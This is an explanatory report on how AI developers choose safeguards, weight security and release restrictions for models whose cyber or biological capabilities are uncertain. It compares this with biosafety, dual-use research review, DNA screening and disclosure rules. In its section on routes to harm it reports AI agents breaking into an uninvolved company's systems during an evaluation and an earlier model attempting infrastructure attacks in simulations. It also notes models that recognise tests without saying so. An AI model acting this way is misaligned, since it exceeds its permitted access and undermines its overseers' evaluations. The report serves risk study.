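# Securing and restricting AI models whose dangerous cyber or biological capabilities are uncertain

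## Why a developer may not know what its model can do

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test each new model for skills that could do severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. The results help them decide who inside the company may use the model, how closely to guard its underlying files, which requests it should refuse and which customers get access. Often the tests don't establish whether a model has such a skill before the developer has to make these decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had that ability. For the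 more than three weeks in between, OpenAI had to choose safeguards without having established how capable the model was, and some work on the model continued throughout.

### Weights, training and unplanned skills

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of learned numbers. A computer combines them with a user's text to work out, piece by piece, what text should come next. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Many developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

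The weights start out as random numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next piece with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, or lets the model attempt tasks and reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the model was pretrained on web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then fine-tuned to turn it into an assistant. Anthropic keeps copies of the model from different stages of training, called snapshots, and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The helpful-only version is useful for testing because a model trained to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil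 it.

A developer chooses a model's training data and tasks, but doesn't specify the combination of abilities the model gains from them. To find a security flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, and test guesses about where it will go wrong. Ordinary debugging takes the same skills. Biological research and weapons development also often use the same materials and technology, which makes harmful work hard to tell from useful work (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

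Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest case so far. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," the company wrote of the model's cyber skills, as quoted on the investor Tunguz's blog. It attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old, in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the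 best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations for defensive work.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Testing a finished model reduces uncertainty about its capabilities but does not eliminate it. Testers may fail to elicit all of the model's capabilities, success in a test may not carry over to real-world use, and new tools may add capabilities after release. The harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

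Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may give the model tools, let it reason in writing before it answers, draw many answers and keep the best, rewrite their instructions after each failure, or train the model further on the task. Any of these can turn a failure into a success, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. For Mythos Preview, the company ran automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Even so, it discovered late in the evaluation that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Trials with human participants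 take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that the released model had comparable ability.

Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic measured significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, and the model did not always state it. Testers therefore cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal every case in which it treats the situation as a test, though such awareness does not prove that the model is holding anything back.

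Real-world ability is hardest to judge from tests in biology, where results differ sharply with the kind of task. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists working within their own specialities averaged 22.1%. Anthropic also asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a challenging virus whose production is already described in the published literature. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The groups were small. Anthropic adds that there would still be a significant gap between having a perfect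 protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

There is less evidence from laboratories. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with access got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. They also cite a 2026 study of eight sets of purely digital tasks, in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. These results suggest that models help novices far more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. But the laboratory study used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for the much stronger models released since. According to a later analysis cited in the review, such studies also overstate how much a lack of hands-on skill limits novices.

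Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws to check. Even an accurate high score doesn't necessarily predict a disaster. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, discusses the argument that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair argument against treating benchmark scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weaker evidence that the skill is harmless, because safeguards, alert defenders or too little time since the launch could also explain the lack of a catastrophe.

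After a hosted model is released, the software around it may change even if its weights do not. Software called scaffolding lets a model plan a long task, call other tools, read the results and try again. Chan and colleagues conclude that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can even produce help that the model alone would have refused. They cite laboratory experiments in which o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote scripts that directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. If robots take over more of the bench work, the barrier that held back the novices in the randomized study could fall without any change to the model. But the size of the effect varies. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol by itself with an expanded set of tools, its five runs averaged 4.0 critical errors, barely fewer than the people it had assisted made.

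The remaining uncertainty comes from factors outside the model, which a developer can estimate but mostly cannot control. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools they already have, so it differs between users. A lone amateur gains information and troubleshooting advice, as Chan and colleagues describe, but still lacks skill and equipment, which an organized group can pool. A state programme gains less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, though a modest gain may matter more in its hands. Measured uplift also depends on the comparison. Anthropic measures uplift in biology against the tools available in 2023, and comparing the same model with the AI models now on the market would give a smaller figure. Defences also change the outcome. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix, and a DNA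 supplier that screens its orders can stop a design from becoming a physical molecule.

### Three routes to harm

A model's dangerous capabilities can cause harm if a customer misuses the hosted model, a thief copies the weights, or the model itself acts without authorization. Each of these risks requires a different protection.

When someone misuses a hosted model, every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can train the model to refuse, run a misuse classifier (a separate automatic check that blocks or flags dangerous exchanges), ask users to prove who they are, and close accounts. It can also repair safeguards that fail.

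The developer can't rely on any of these safeguards if somebody steals the weights. A thief can run the model on private machines, with no classifier screening requests and no account for the developer to close, and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. The developer can't get the copy back, so it has to protect the model beforehand, by keeping the files out of reach and perhaps by leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, which may be months before any customer sees the model.

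A model can take unauthorized actions without a malicious person directing it. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. OpenAI later built a simulation from the evaluation's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer's own test, modelled on an incident that had already happened, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other kinds of situations. The protections against unauthorized actions are isolated test environments, narrow network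 permissions, monitoring that can halt an agent in the middle of an action, and training the model to keep to its assignment. They have to be in place during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes growing risk to the development and internal testing of models.

### How cyber differs from biology

Testers can measure cyber skill directly by having a model attack real software. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. Such an attack either takes control of the machine or fails, so graders don't have to estimate how plausible it looks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's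 ability to turn flaws into usable attacks and link them into complete chains. These tests still leave some doubt about real-world attacks, because a test network seldom has a security team watching it.

Testers will not make and release a dangerous pathogen to check whether a model's biological advice works. Instead, they test parts of the process, using written answers, protocols, computer designs and laboratory work with safe substitutes, and infer from the results how much the model could help with the whole process. Anthropic says that unwritten laboratory know-how, practical constraints and the difficulty of obtaining materials remain hard to quantify. It also wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

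Cyber skill also brings benefits sooner than biological skill does. A flaw that a model finds can go to the software's maintainers the same day, and OpenAI was already reporting two zero-days that Astra had discovered during an evaluation. Keeping a cyber-capable model from the public therefore immediately deprives defenders of that help. Biological skill serves medicine too, but a vaccine or drug still has to pass through laboratories and clinical trials. Mistakes are also harder to undo in biology. Engineers can patch software and restore many systems from backups, whereas a contagious pathogen keeps spreading while researchers look for a countermeasure. Cyberattacks can still do lasting harm, though, since an attack on a hospital can kill patients and some machines go unpatched for years. A developer can usually learn more about a model's cyber skill by testing harder, but in biology it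 may have to decide while still uncertain what the model can do.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for such decisions. It mainly defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability set in advance, and the safeguards the developer will require when a model reaches each one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organization METR, lists twelve companies with such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards before release if a model reaches its High level, and also during development if the model reaches its Critical level. The company was revising the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has thresholds, but since rewriting it in February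 2026 the company has put more weight on regular reports that assess the overall risk from all its models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection. A threshold takes effect only when someone judges that a model has reached it, or decides to act as though it had, and all four kinds of uncertainty affect that judgment. A developer may also restrict a model when its framework doesn't require it to, as Anthropic says it did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

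## How biology and computer security handle hazards not yet measured

Since the 1970s, biologists have worked with newly made or newly discovered organisms of unknown danger, and have had to choose precautions before they could measure the danger. Computer-security researchers face a related problem whenever they find a software flaw, because the same information helps both fixers and attackers. Some AI safety policies borrow openly from this experience. For example, Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its first policy, from 2023, on laboratory biosafety levels.

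### Containment matched to estimated risk

In the early 1970s researchers learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Nobody knew, for example, whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could harm the people who handled it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

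Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had almost no data on the hazards, so they sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched the containment to the estimate. Containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments for which no existing containment seemed sufficient. They also agreed to start with strict precautions and loosen them as evidence came in. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into the NIH Guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of funding. It relaxed them in steps over the following years, as the feared hazards did not appear.

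Laboratories now use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and protective cabinets for agents that cause moderate disease. Level 3 requires controlled airflow and closed entrances for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. At level 4, staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets to handle agents that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment.

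The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the agent. When the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared in early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised laboratories to grow it only at level 3 but let them run routine diagnostic tests at level 2. Under the US government's biosafety manual, if a poorly understood agent is closely related to a level 4 agent, laboratories must handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a change.

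NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed requiring an institution's biosafety committee to ask NIH for the minimum containment level for any emerging or novel agent without an established classification, and to wait for the answer before approving the work. The draft definition of a novel agent includes organisms designed with the help of AI. Anyone requesting lower containment for a more dangerous agent would have to justify it by describing the agent, every modification and the planned experiments. The request would also need the committee's risk assessment, a proposed containment level for each operation, and supporting data, such as experiments showing that the agent had lost some of its ability to cause disease.

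Institutions currently need NIH approval to lower containment for any project, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). Under the draft policy, NIH would still make the first decision on agents in the two highest risk groups and would publish the reductions it approved. Local committees could then apply those decisions to later projects and make their own decisions about less dangerous agents. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and post incident reports publicly. They could report near misses confidentially, and NIH could not use those reports to punish them unless an infection or a release into the environment had occurred. NIH took comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication.

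### Review before the work and before publication

Containment protects against accidents but not against harmful use of the results. That problem became acute in late 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Both had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that most resemble humans in how they catch influenza. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread from person to person.

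Both teams had NIH funding, and both had finished their experiments before a US biosecurity advisory board examined the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out key details. Influenza researchers paused this line of work in January. In March the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers in full, by a unanimous vote for Kawaoka's and a split vote for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June 2012. Because the experiments were already finished, the reviewers could only choose how widely to spread the results and could no longer ask the teams to use a safer virus or a different experiment.

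Supporters of the work, including Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, argued that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory and that the results would help people prepare for one. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the formal assessment came only after the controversy. He adds that the work did not help to predict the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus. A single pandemic is weak evidence about the value of influenza research, but his objection about timing holds whether or not the work was beneficial.

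The US government responded with a series of policies on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for such research, limited to 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result. A second policy gave the funded institutions matching review duties (Federal Register, 2014). In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals before funding them. The funding agencies decided which proposals to refer to the department's panel, which saw only a handful in its first years.

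According to NIH, a May 2024 policy merged the earlier ones. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that it vastly expanded which agents and experiments needed review and put substantial new burdens on researchers. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also required that the 2024 policy be replaced.

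The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), drops the list of agents and defines the research by its outcome. Agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if it could do serious damage to society. If a project only has the potential for such a result, the researcher and the institution must assess its risks and benefits, and a new independent federal body must review it before the agency decides. "Potential" means that experts would expect the result with "a non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome that is highly unlikely doesn't count. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work meets the definition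 must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

By the end of 2026, the ban had progressed further than the review system meant to accompany it. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the effective date. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review mechanisms. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all potential gain-of-function projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

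In the same account, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says he thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy will discourage infectious-disease research in general.

The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals. It does cover laboratory work to build an agent designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor AI in biology through an interagency group instead of barring funds for it. Institutions without federal funding are only strongly encouraged to follow the rules, and requiring them to do so would take further legal action.

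### Control of people and materials

A different set of rules governs who may hold dangerous organisms. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US senators and news organizations, and five people died. Congress responded in 2002 by greatly strengthening the select agent rules, which cover several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it possesses any of them, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory and a security plan, report any theft, loss or release, and admit federal inspectors. These duties apply to private laboratories too, and violating them can be a crime. The 2026 gain-of-function policy leaves them unchanged.

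The rules depend on accurate records and effective vetting. In 2014 staff found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and no inventory had listed them. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who had legitimate access to the bacterium. He died before any trial. He might well have passed the FBI's current checks if they had existed then.

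Controlling samples also matters less if a laboratory can order the DNA and build the organism. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and government, beginning with voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s. A supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, since every digital design must go through it to become a physical molecule. But they warn that comparison with known sequences becomes less reliable as AI tools produce working designs that look unlike anything in nature.

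The government first issued guidance on screening in 2010 and later revised it, partly because of the spread of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory (Federal Register, 2023). In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to use screened suppliers, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. The May 2025 executive order required that framework to be revised.

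The new version came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Recipients of federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and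 the violation can count against the whole institution.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable but points out that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed similar reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Gronvall noted that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in use.

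Many DNA suppliers want a law requiring all suppliers to screen. Gammack, writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that companies that screen face costs and delays and may lose orders to competitors that don't. In June, an open letter published by GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026) made the same demand on behalf of researchers, security experts and former White House officials. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined version early in its next session. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that US conditions for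 market access could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

### Disclosure deadlines and export controls

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the vendor, then publishes it when a fix is released or a fixed period ends. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which helps attackers until a fix exists, and telling only the vendor, who may then leave the flaw unrepaired for years. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days. The deadline is much shorter if attackers are already using the flaw.

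Google's 90-day deadline led to a public dispute with Microsoft in January 2015. Microsoft had scheduled a Windows fix for January 13 and asked Google to wait. Google published the flaw on January 11, when the 90 days ran out, and Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk rather than wait two more days. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a fix. An advantage of the deadline is that people don't have to agree first on how dangerous a flaw is. But it relies on a repair being possible and on someone having time to make it. A model that finds thousands of flaws, as Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, could give maintainers more work than they can finish in 90 days.

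Governments have also tried to restrict the tools themselves, with worse results. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to its control list. The states wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But they defined the controlled items by what the software does to a computer, and defenders test their own networks with tools that do much the same things. The controls also covered technical knowledge. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers objected that they might need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor, or even to discuss it with a colleague abroad. Because of the legal complications, HP withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo at which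 researchers pass the flaws they find to manufacturers.

The Commerce Department dropped its draft. In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and US rules with a wider exception for defensive work took effect in March 2022. Fixing the definition took more than eight years, and people who tried to follow the law were the most exposed to the legal uncertainty during that time.

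### The critics' case and the reply

Critics say that dual-use review in biology was slow, narrow and easy to avoid, and the record supports much of this. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* points out that a National Academies committee had named most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy by 2004, in what is usually called the Fink report. The H5N1 teams still did their experiments several years later without a binding review. Poliovirus was synthesized in 2002, but verified requirements for DNA screening came in 2026, and they bind only people who take federal money. The 2012 policy covered 15 agents, so an equally worrying experiment on any other agent fell outside it. Researchers largely decided for themselves whether their work needed review, and they could avoid the question by using private funding.

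Defenders of the older system reply that its scope was deliberately narrow, since a short list spared ordinary research on infectious disease. The tuberculosis projects now on hold suggest that a broader scope can delay such research. Partial control can also be worth having. A supplier that screens orders removes the easiest source of dangerous DNA even if others remain, and someone who has to look for a supplier that doesn't screen loses time and may attract attention. The 2026 policy also addresses some of the complaints about self-assessment, because the new federal body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work doesn't need review.

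Neither side can show how many attacks or accidents the rules prevented, but the critics have better evidence about delays. The government stopped work quickly in both 2014 and 2025, then took three years the first time and more than a year the second to settle the terms for resuming it. Biosafety levels have avoided this problem because a laboratory can begin under strict containment, knowing what evidence would justify relaxing it. An AI developer that restricts a model as a precaution can do the same by writing down, on the day it imposes the restriction, what results would justify lifting it.

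### Counterparts for AI models

Most of these rules have weaker counterparts in AI development. A laboratory can destroy a culture or account for every vial, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them with almost no effort and leave the original in place. A pathogen has few legitimate users, but a general-purpose model with dangerous capabilities may also write software for millions of customers. Private developers mostly review their own work, and no US inspectors have powers over them like those that select agent inspectors have over laboratories. More dangerous tools also aren't reliably restricted. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

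| Rule in biology or computer security | Counterpart for an AI model | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict containment for a poorly understood agent | Strong safeguards until tests justify weaker ones | One leaked copy of the weights ends containment for good. |
| Evidence and outside approval before a laboratory lowers containment | Written test results before a developer relaxes a restriction | The developer usually sets the standard, runs the tests and approves the change itself. |
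| Review of an experiment before it starts | Review before a large training run, including limits on biological training data | Training may produce skills that nobody planned, so the proposal tells reviewers less. |
| Review before publication | Review before release of a model or its weights | A paper still needs a skilled reader, whereas a model can do part of the work itself. |
| Registration, vetting and inventories for select agents | Background checks, access limits and a record of every copy of the weights | A thief can take a copy without leaving a gap in the inventory, and no inspector visits. |
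| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Misuse classifiers and verified-user programmes | A model has many more uses than a DNA sequence, so harmful requests are harder to tell from ordinary ones. |
| Disclosure of a software flaw with a deadline | Private reports of safeguard failures, with time for a repair | The developer can repair a hosted model but not the copies of an open-weight model. |
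| Exemptions for defenders in export controls | Early or wider access for security teams | Defenders and attackers make similar requests, and the developer alone decides whom to trust. |

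## Choosing a protection level when tests cannot settle the question

Safety frameworks define dangerous ability by the harm it could cause, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, but tests produce scores. To relate scores to harm, a developer has to describe how an attack would happen, test the model on the hardest parts, estimate the most the model might be able to do, and allow for improvements after the test. If it is still unclear whether the model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

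### From a threat scenario to a decision

A threat scenario specifies an attacker, a goal and the obstacles that currently stop the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes computer security scenarios that include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so its tests concentrate on those. How informative the tests are depends on whether that hypothesis is right. If novices are instead held back by the difficulty of getting materials, a model can score highly on troubleshooting without adding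 much danger.

Testers then try to bring out as much of the model's ability as they can with the safeguards off. They can use a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra for the more severe Critical level in biology. For the High level, OpenAI tested the ordinary model and counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately high estimate. It compared the results with thresholds based on expert performance.

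| Biology test | Threshold based on experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, though it passed the one for unwritten knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols, because models may be near the highest scores the tests can usefully measure. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, instead excluded refusals when scoring its virology test, on which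 an earlier version of Astra scored 57.8%.

OpenAI has less to compare a score with at the Critical level, which concerns novel threats and expert attackers. It used four tests, three of them new, and set preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and advice from outside experts. It surveyed 14 of those experts about the new tests. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology, but that conclusion depends on the experts' guesses as much as on the scores.

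Even when refusals are counted as correct answers, a test can understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, since stronger elicitation might bring out more capability. A developer therefore needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Any such margin relies on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and more rigorous testing of the current model won't show whether that forecast is right.

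### Protecting once danger is shown, or until it is ruled out

When tests cannot establish whether a model has reached a danger threshold, a developer can follow one of two rules. A rule-in approach adds protection once tests show that the model is dangerous, while a rule-out approach adds it unless tests show that the model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the rule-out approach. The company explained that year that it had to strengthen protection if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

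Protecting a harmless model mostly hurts its legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Anthropic's classifiers block most biology research tasks in Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the model, and pass those requests to an older one. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra could interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks that seem unrelated to security. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected can lead to the deaths of people who may never have used it. Although the developer can tighten a hosted model's safeguards later, doing so won't undo an attack.

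A simple calculation can weigh the error of leaving a dangerous model unprotected against the error of protecting a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that protection would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of protecting it. Protection is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm were a thousand times the cost, a 0.1% chance of danger would be enough. Nobody can measure *H* well, so the formula doesn't give developers an exact cut-off, but it does show why a lack of proof is a poor reason to leave a model unprotected when the possible harm is very large. Waiting for proof makes more sense when the harm is limited and repairable, or when *C* is high, for example because protection deprives defenders of a tool they need.

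Tests cannot strictly rule out danger, because no number of failed attempts proves that the next one will fail. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what "sufficiently far below" means, including how many attempts it will make.

### What a small number of attempts can establish

Suppose testers run a model 30 times on an attack, each attempt is independent, and all 30 fail. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. An attacker using a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures without a success, and they can seldom repeat a long and expensive test that often.

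In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would be very unlikely, as would three or fewer if it were 65%. The result therefore gives little information about how reliable the model is. It does show that the model can complete the attack, and even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

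A few successes can thus establish that an ability exists, while a long run of failures only puts an upper limit on how often it might appear. Neither calculation accounts for weak elicitation. If the testers gave the model poor instructions or the wrong tools, the 9.5% limit applies only to attempts under those conditions, and a better-equipped attacker might do much more.

### Three precautionary designations

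Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. The company had not determined that the model needed these safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card, its tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, virology questions and attempts to evade DNA screening. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

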